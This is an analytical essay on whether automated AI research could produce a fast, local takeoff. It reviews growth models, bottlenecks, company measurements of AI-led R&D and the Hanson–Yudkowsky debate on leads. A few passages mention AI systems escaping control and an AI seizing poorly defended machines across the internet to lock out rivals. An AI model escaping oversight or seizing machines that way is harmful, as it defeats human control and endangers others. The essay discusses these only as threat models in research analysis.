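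The question is then whether small experiments can replace big ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, though it is unclear how well this works for the largest models. The transformer is a discouraging example, since most of its advantage appeared only in large runs. AI researchers would also have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement that lets a company learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size gives it a thousand times as many useful experiments, but the number is then fixed again.

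### More and better chips

A company could also get more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and AI could help design chips and earn the money to buy them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software, hardware and the rest of the economy together. Research in one area makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

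*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, calculates that AI would need to do only 13% of tasks for explosive growth if it took over the same share in every sector. Tasks in hardware research matter most because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker there. Automating one of them does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

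The 13% is low because the calculation sets σ between tasks at 1, which rules out bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in some field of research. If σ is 1, multiplying the AI labour 10,000-fold raises the field's output 3.3-fold, a millionfold increase raises it sixfold, and output can keep growing without limit. If σ is 0.61, a value from another model of automation, output can never exceed about 1.4 times what people would produce alone. Davidson and colleagues themselves think bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but also that an economy just past the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to reach it.

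Hardware is also slow to improve. A new training method can be in use within days, while a better chip needs a production line and often a new factory. The hardware loop could sustain a takeoff that lasts years, but it would do little to keep a software explosion going if computing power ran out in the third month.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Tadepalli used the 0.61 from that other model to study how tasks that only people can do would hold back AI research. He separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

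If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. With σ at 0.61, AI that does half of the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, even if its labour is unlimited and free. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do nearly every task, but there isn't enough of it. Chips that can run the equivalent of 500 researchers add at most 500 researchers' worth of work, however versatile the AI is.

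Each kind of progress has its own r, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is the 1.07 mentioned earlier. For capability, r is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles with the same doubling of research. His central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At the central estimate, one doubling of research raises the limit about 11-fold.

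The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He uses the human times for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that he attributes to better software, because a software explosion would have to happen without more chips.

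This makes capability look like the easier condition, but it assumes that only length makes a task hard. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly about software. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, but workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance. If choosing a good research question stays difficult even as time horizons grow, the true capability figure could be far below 3.45.

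Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a random value for every uncertain input.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---:|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% in the first row is how often values from Tadepalli's input ranges satisfy his two conditions. He chose each range to cover the published estimates, and he says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Someone who trusted different studies would get a different percentage. For example, using only the estimate of efficiency progress based on the cost of running models would put efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest of the other three estimates he used, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. Using only that estimate would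 put efficiency returns at 0.10 and leave almost no chance of an explosion.

Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

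The model also counts only the computing needed to run AI researchers, not the computing needed for their experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions as only an efficiency gain on one task, which could make an explosion look harder.

### How many researchers can work at once

In the basic model, λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.5 and software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months, 390 million times as many researchers could double it in ten minutes.

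In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any one time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments are similar, because a training run includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but don't make each run faster.

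Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the basic model's conclusion still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises more slowly than the technology improves, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

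AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy of a model can start with the same knowledge as existing copies and read all their experiment logs, without months of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

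Hardly anyone has studied when adding more AI agents to a research problem stops helping. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem for a fixed period, which AI companies could do now. The fixed period is important because, over a longer one, the agents use up the easy improvements, and the slower progress that follows would look like a coordination failure.

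### How long each generation takes

In the basic model, every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Ord argues that this hides an important variable, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes. An AI has to think of an improvement and test it, and someone may then have to train a new model before the improvement helps with the next one.

Ord proves a theorem about when such a loop would make capability infinite by a finite date. It requires two things:

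- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In symbols, the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Capability grows without limit over those generations.

Whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time depends far more on how long each generation takes than on how much it improves the AI. Suppose every generation takes three months and squares the AI's capability, starting from 2. Capability is 65,536 after a year and a 78-digit number after two, but it is always finite. Now suppose each generation adds only 1, but the first takes six months, the second three, the third a month and a half, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into one year, so capability becomes infinite by the end of it.

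Capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generations shorten quickly enough. If they take 6 months, then 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. But the first thousand generations would still take less than four years.

The theorem rules out infinite growth unless generation times fall towards zero, which Ord thinks very unlikely. But it permits growth that gets faster every year, so it offers little reassurance about fast takeoff. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, for example, is accelerating but would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Ord regards accelerating growth as the default if each generation brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out infinite growth, because the result depends on what happens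 later.

A minimum generation time delays progress, but progress still accelerates. In the earlier example with r at 1.39, software became about 370 times better in 17 months. If AI researchers benefit from improvements only when a new generation arrives every three months, the same equation gives about 27 months for that improvement. With six-month generations, it gives about 34. The extra 10 to 17 months could matter enormously to anyone trying to prepare.

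Three months is a realistic figure, since Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take that long or longer. They also say a company can shorten or avoid this wait by continuing to improve one model after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability with a shorter run. Nobody knows how much either approach can achieve. Other loops are much shorter. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A loop that requires replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

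Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once generation times stop falling, and then level off near some limit. The type of chip, the type of algorithm or the available data could set that limit below the highest possible intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When research is very productive, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the loop can amplify progress, and the growing difficulty of research can later end the amplification.

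### Data

Leading models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples that experts write. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that does the job better than they do.

In mathematics and programming, companies have partly escaped this limit through reinforcement learning, because a computer can check which of a model's attempts succeed. Much of AI research also suits this approach, because an AI can change some training code and quickly see whether the training goes better. Biology suits it less well, since a cell culture takes days to grow and the result may be ambiguous. Some also argue that most algorithmic progress works by getting more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage would matter less in every field.

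A shortage of data might not stop the feedback loop, but it could limit what the loop improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient training methods, from the broad ones that most work requires. An AI that is very good at making AI training more efficient could keep accelerating that work without becoming much better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks that lack a clear way to score the answer. A software explosion could then run to completion and still leave AI below human level in some important abilities.

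### From capability to effects in the world

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effect on society more than the pace of AI itself. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society.

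Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to find out whether a drug is safe. The group wants researchers to ask which parts of drug testing could be sped up, for example by testing on computer models, and which rules need to change.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect world output to respond slowly, and so to doubt a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test, but it is a weaker reason to expect AI capability to improve slowly. An AI company doesn't need a drug regulator's approval to use its newest model for its own research, and it can reorganise a few thousand employees far more easily than a country can reorganise its hospitals. Slow adoption would still slow the feedback loop indirectly, because companies that earn less from AI can buy fewer chips.

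Institutions also slow some uses more than others. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both vaccines and viruses, but someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person, while a virus spreads by itself. People who ignore the rules, and AI systems that escape control, also don't have to wait for institutions to approve what they do. So if AI becomes much more capable while institutions change at their usual speed, harmful uses could arrive well before many of the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and this possible lag is one reason to take their claim seriously.

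### Which brakes would prevent acceleration

Five of the brakes could stop a software explosion from sustaining itself, but each does so only under a particular condition.

| Brake | Prevents sustained acceleration if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | σ is below 1 and the stock of chips stays fixed | May raise the r that acceleration requires |
| Human-only tasks | Capability returns are below 1 | Delays it until AI does most tasks |
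| Efficiency | Efficiency returns are below 1 | Acceleration is slow if returns are barely above 1 |
| Working in parallel | The ceiling rises too slowly | May delay it |
| Generation time | Never by itself | Delays it and rules out infinite growth |
| Data | AI research itself lacks quick feedback | Limits which abilities improve |
| Institutions | Never by themselves | Delay effects on the world and slow the purchase of chips |

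The five brakes differ in how much progress they would allow before it slowed. Weak efficiency returns could still allow the large burst described earlier, in which software becomes 2,000 times better in 17 months. A shortage of experiments would allow much less progress. If σ is 0.5 and computing and labour have equal weight, research effort can at most double, so millions of AI researchers would achieve about as much as a company could by doubling both its staff and its chips. The missing data on experiments would be especially valuable because they bear on both the burst and the long-run acceleration.

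Progress could also be too fast to manage even if it stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, that would not be an explosion under any of the models here, but Ord points out that it would still produce a decade of progress every year.

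## Measurements of how far AI already speeds up AI research

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on facts that only AI companies know, and Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing some of them in 2026. Their figures are evidence about how much of the research AI does, how much this speeds up progress, and whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and chips.

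AI's effect can be large on one of these measures and small on another. AI could do 60% of a company's research tasks but barely speed up its research, if those tasks were the quick ones. A company could also double its research pace with AI's help and then slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues call the condition in the last question "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. A company with a fixed staff and stock of chips would meet this condition if it made its software three times better in one year, four times better in the next and five times better in the year after. If it managed three times, then two and a half, then two, AI might be helping a great deal, but progress would be slowing. Cunningham and colleagues prefer their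 term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous research. In their model, acceleration can sustain itself before AI does all the work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written over 80% of the code that the company approved and added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure measures the share of code, not of working time, and engineers still decide what to build, direct Claude, and review its code.

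A later Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring the share of research that AI does. Chan and colleagues describe it as the proportion of research and development (R&D) work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People led the other 74%, though AI probably helped with much of it. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how much of their R&D is AI-led, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

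OpenAI instead measures the share of tasks its agents complete. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), a November post, estimated that in October the agents completed unaided 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

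So the 46% is a share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not of all research at OpenAI. It also depends on the mix of tasks. If researchers delegated only monitoring and coding tasks, in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then delegated three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. The rate could also fall without the agents getting worse, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool.

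OpenAI's earlier post of the same title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gives more detail on how people and agents divide the work. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

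### Why automating 80% of the work may not make research five times faster

Suppose a person spends 100 hours on a research project, 80 of them writing code, running experiments and collecting results, and 20 choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI takes over the 80 hours, the project still needs 20 hours of human work, so it can be at most five times faster. Each row of the table adds one more complication.

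| Added assumption | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI does its part instantly | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| A person spends 12 hours checking AI's work | 100 | 32 | 3.1 |
| AI takes 8 hours to do its part | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Experiments take 60 hours to run | 160 | 100 | 1.6 |

The researcher could work on another project during the 60 hours, but that project would need experiments too, so this helps only if the company has spare chips.

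The calculation also assumes that AI does 80% of all the work. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and AI now writes 80% of the code, AI has taken over 40% of the work, so the engineer can work at most about 1.7 times as fast as before. By the same arithmetic, Claude leading 26% of R&D could by itself make Anthropic's R&D at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

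The limit on the speed-up is fivefold at 80% automation, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. If AI took over an equal share of the work every month, most of the speed-up would come in the last few months, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. But the last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, and OpenAI expects such tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

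This calculation leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had never thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so the estimate doesn't mean the company gained four years of progress.

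### More code than output

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

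In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the small sample, the survey's framing, the coarse questions, and its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The eightfold rise in code is hard to explain by faster coding alone. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if engineers' other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise their output of code only up to a limit. An engineer who used to spend half the week on design, meetings and review, and still needed the same amount of these for each piece of code, could at most double their output. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or the extra code needs less of that work, perhaps because the code matters less.

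Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that much of the extra code written with AI matters less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). At the top of that range, programmers wrote more than twice as much code per release. AI researchers don't publish apps, but they could have the same problem if AI lets them try far more ideas and good ideas are no more common than before.

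Test results can also make AI's code look more useful than it is. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its fix. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fixes that pass these tests would not be accepted into the project's official code. A fix can pass every test and still be confusing or make later work harder. If a maintainer has to rewrite half of the passing fixes, the score includes work that people still do.

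Some studies have the opposite bias and probably underestimate the speedup. In an influential 2025 trial, METR found that AI reduced the productivity of experienced open-source developers. In a second study, some developers left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) thinks the newer estimate is probably a lower bound. The second study also probably lacked data on the most active AI users, who may be most like researchers at an AI company.

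### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

The 20 hours of work that the AI in the example couldn't do were mostly judgment, which researchers often call "research taste". Two tests of this judgment have given very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. Each model received a fixed AI research problem, then repeatedly designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent wrote and ran the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't score higher by programming better. Between them, 24 human experts attempted the eight tasks, and the best expert attempt at each task set the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste.

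Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, and the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This could ease the shortage of computing for experiments, because if AI needs less than half as much computing to learn the same thing, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of more than twice as many. If the trend lasted another year, efficiency would rise another 16-fold, though eight tasks are a small basis for expecting that.

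*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in August, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the estimate for humans was 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so the differences between models may be noise, but the gap between the models and the human estimate is probably real.

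TasteVal and TASTE differ most in feedback. In TasteVal, a model runs an experiment, sees the result and tries again to improve its score. In TASTE, the model has to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work, and it can't run an experiment to check its judgment. Reinforcement learning suits problems like those in TasteVal much better. A model can also beat every expert in TasteVal, whereas TASTE scores models against the experts' judgments, so a model would lose marks for being right when the experts were wrong.

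Anthropic's experience fits this explanation. In one project, it had Claude agents look for ways for a weak AI to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak AI and the strong one trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

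Claude also seems to be getting better at smaller decisions that have no score. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

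If AI gets very good at answering research questions but stays poor at choosing them, the people who choose them will become the bottleneck. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because paradigm-changing ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for progress within the current approach, but the argument would be weaker if, as Byrnes thinks, that approach lacks the central idea.

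### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

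*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of AI's contribution, which matters most to the feedback loop.

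The pace of AI progress can also double without AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the new doubling comes on top of that one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and METR's finding has a similar limit.

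The recent change can look like a single jump or a faster trend, depending on which models one includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

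If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

- Capabilities improve through better software and through more training compute. If software normally provides half of the improvement and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it provides two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
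- Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold from its internal models. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the boost it was then seeing, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and estimates that about fivefold would be enough if the boost means that researchers do everything faster. METR's finding favours the lower estimates, because AI could hardly have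 caused most of a doubling by October if a doubling took a fortyfold boost.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Anthropic was still hiring people and buying chips while its pace doubled, so the doubling doesn't show what would happen if the hiring and buying stopped. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work that out from public data in a paper published before METR's assessment.

They start from the index mentioned above, on which raising a model's score by one point with fixed training compute takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. They put r, the returns to research effort, at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. With r at 1, keeping up the pace of progress after a 15% improvement in software takes 15% more research effort. So once the company stops adding people and chips, progress slows unless each extra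 point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI had made them four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 came out, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point. An average gain of 15% per point would have required AI to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

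That conclusion depends heavily on the value of r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the 9% is already above it. If r is 0.83, as it was for the chess program Stockfish, the threshold is about 19%. The conclusion depends just as much on when the gain occurred. If the whole fourfold increase came in the last eight points, each point corresponded to a gain of 19%. If the true increase over those points was only twofold, each corresponded to 9%. All of these figures are probably too high as measures of research effort, because they describe what people produce, and research also needs experiments.

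Acceleration could also sustain itself for a while and then stop, if AI is much better at improving some parts of training than others. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But if training a model involves two steps that take equal time, and AI makes one of them 52 times faster without improving the other, the total time falls only by about half. Speeding up the faster step further would then save almost nothing.

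Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could publish to narrow all this down.

| What companies could publish | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train each model since 2024 | How fast software is improving |
| Spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI for research | How fast total research effort is growing |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | How much of that effort is human |
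| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI adds to research |
| Trials that give staff more capable AI at random | How much each gain in capability is worth |
| Trials that give teams different amounts of labour and computing | Whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips |

The largest gap in the data is spending on running AI for research, for which outsiders have no figures. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

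The trials with labour and computing would be expensive, but a company could lower the cost by using AI agents in place of some of the people. It would be cheaper still to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because these managers decide every week whether a project needs another researcher or more chips.

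## Whether one project could pull far ahead of the others

If AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic improves its models, that gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals only if AI hasn't sped them up as much. Ten companies can use AI to speed up their AI research at the same time, so evidence that this feedback loop is strong favours a fast takeoff but not necessarily a local one. For a takeoff to be local, improvements have to stay with the project that made them, or one project has to have so much more computing power that it can do more with the same ideas.

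### Gains that stay put and gains that spread

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay in one place, because an AI that finds a better way to think can use it in its next piece of research without selling or explaining it to anyone. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, made in different places by people who copy and trade with one another, so nobody would get far ahead for long.

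Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. By 1962 Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that tried to do that. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video-conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Their long head start hadn't made them radically productive, even at improving their own tools.

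Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps a programmer work but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that does AI research can produce a better researcher. He called this "recursivity" and wrote that such factors were "where I put most of my own attention". Hanson didn't see why AIs should build on their own successes any more than human toolmakers do. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if AI can do nearly all the research, as in the basic model. A company whose AI leads a quarter of the work is somewhere between Engelbart's team and the project Yudkowsky had in mind.

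But a strong feedback loop doesn't guarantee that one project will keep its gains to itself. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and several concern copying. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller differences between winners and losers. He attributed the change mainly to "info becoming much leakier". Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added others. For example, he argued that competitors with very different designs can't easily use each other's improvements. He also argued that many projects can use the same idea but not the same computer, so an AI that seized poorly defended machines across the internet could keep other AIs off them.

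Differences in design currently do little to protect a lead. The leading language models are mostly transformers trained in similar ways, so a method that improves one will often improve the others. Design differences would matter much more if Byrnes is right and someone finds a quite different algorithm that needs few chips.

Hanson also expected larger leads where success depends on a few crucial choices. Such a choice gives the project that makes it a lasting lead only if others can't copy it. The transformer was a crucial choice, but Google published it, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models.

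Hanson has since also argued that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the whole for long, because they grow mainly by trading with the rest. One reply is that this argument applies only to those with something to trade. Horses, for example, didn't share in economic growth once engines could do their work. An AI project that needed nothing from outsiders could likewise grow without them, though today's AI companies still need other people's chips, electricity and money.

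### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects are improving at today's pace, with one four months behind the other. Automation then makes the leader ten times as fast, perhaps through the sudden increase in research labour described earlier. In the next four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at today's pace. The follower has only just reached the level at which the leader sped up, so the lead has grown from four months of progress at today's pace to 40.

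How the gap changes next depends on when the follower speeds up too. The table shows where the two projects stand one year after the leader speeds up, when the leader has made 120 months of progress.

| When the follower becomes ten times as fast | Gap, in months of today's progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 112 | 112 months |
| After four months, on reaching the same level | 40 | 4 months |
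| After two months, by copying or buying access | 22 | About 2 months |
| Immediately | 4 | 12 days |

If the follower automates its research when it reaches the same level, it stays exactly four months behind, but the leader's system is as far ahead as one from 40 months in the future would be today. Which figure matters depends on what the leader wants to do. In a contest to find flaws in each other's software, 40 months of progress could be overwhelming. If the leader needs to build factories or win an election, it has only four months before the follower's AI is as good as the leader's is now.

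If progress keeps accelerating, the difference in capability between a leader and a follower keeps growing. In the earlier example, r is 1.39 and software doubles nine times in about 17 months. Suppose a follower takes the same path four months later. When the follower starts, the leader's software is less than twice as good as the follower's. When the leader finishes its ninth doubling, its software is about 23 times as good, though the follower is still only four months behind. Ord likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. But if the leader then hits a limit and stops improving, the follower catches up four months later, unless the leader has used the time to stop it.

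The lead shrinks to 12 days if both projects speed up at the same time. That could happen if the leader sold its best AI to everyone, including rival researchers, on the day its own staff got it. So how long a company can use a new model before its rivals get something equivalent may matter more than who finishes first.

### What makes leads grow or shrink

A company can lengthen that delay by keeping a model to itself. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the systems that matter for AI research in-house before releasing them, and that much automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. When a more efficient model frees up computing power, the company can also use that power to run more AI researchers.

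Keeping the best model in-house costs money, though. A company that sells nothing will find it hard to buy chips, and in a fast-growing economy it could fall behind rivals that do sell. This matters less if takeoff lasts only six months, since investors have supported unprofitable AI companies for years. A company can also sell what its AI produces without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for one secret project.

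But selling answers also helps competitors, who can train their own models on those answers, a method called distillation. Published research helps them too, as do employees who take what they know to a new job. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far behind a competent follower can fall. Theft can close a gap in a day, but the thief still needs chips to run the model and people who understand it well enough to improve it.

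Secrecy alone didn't protect OpenAI's lead in reasoning models for long. OpenAI announced its first one in September 2024 without publishing the full method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight rival, R1, in January 2025.

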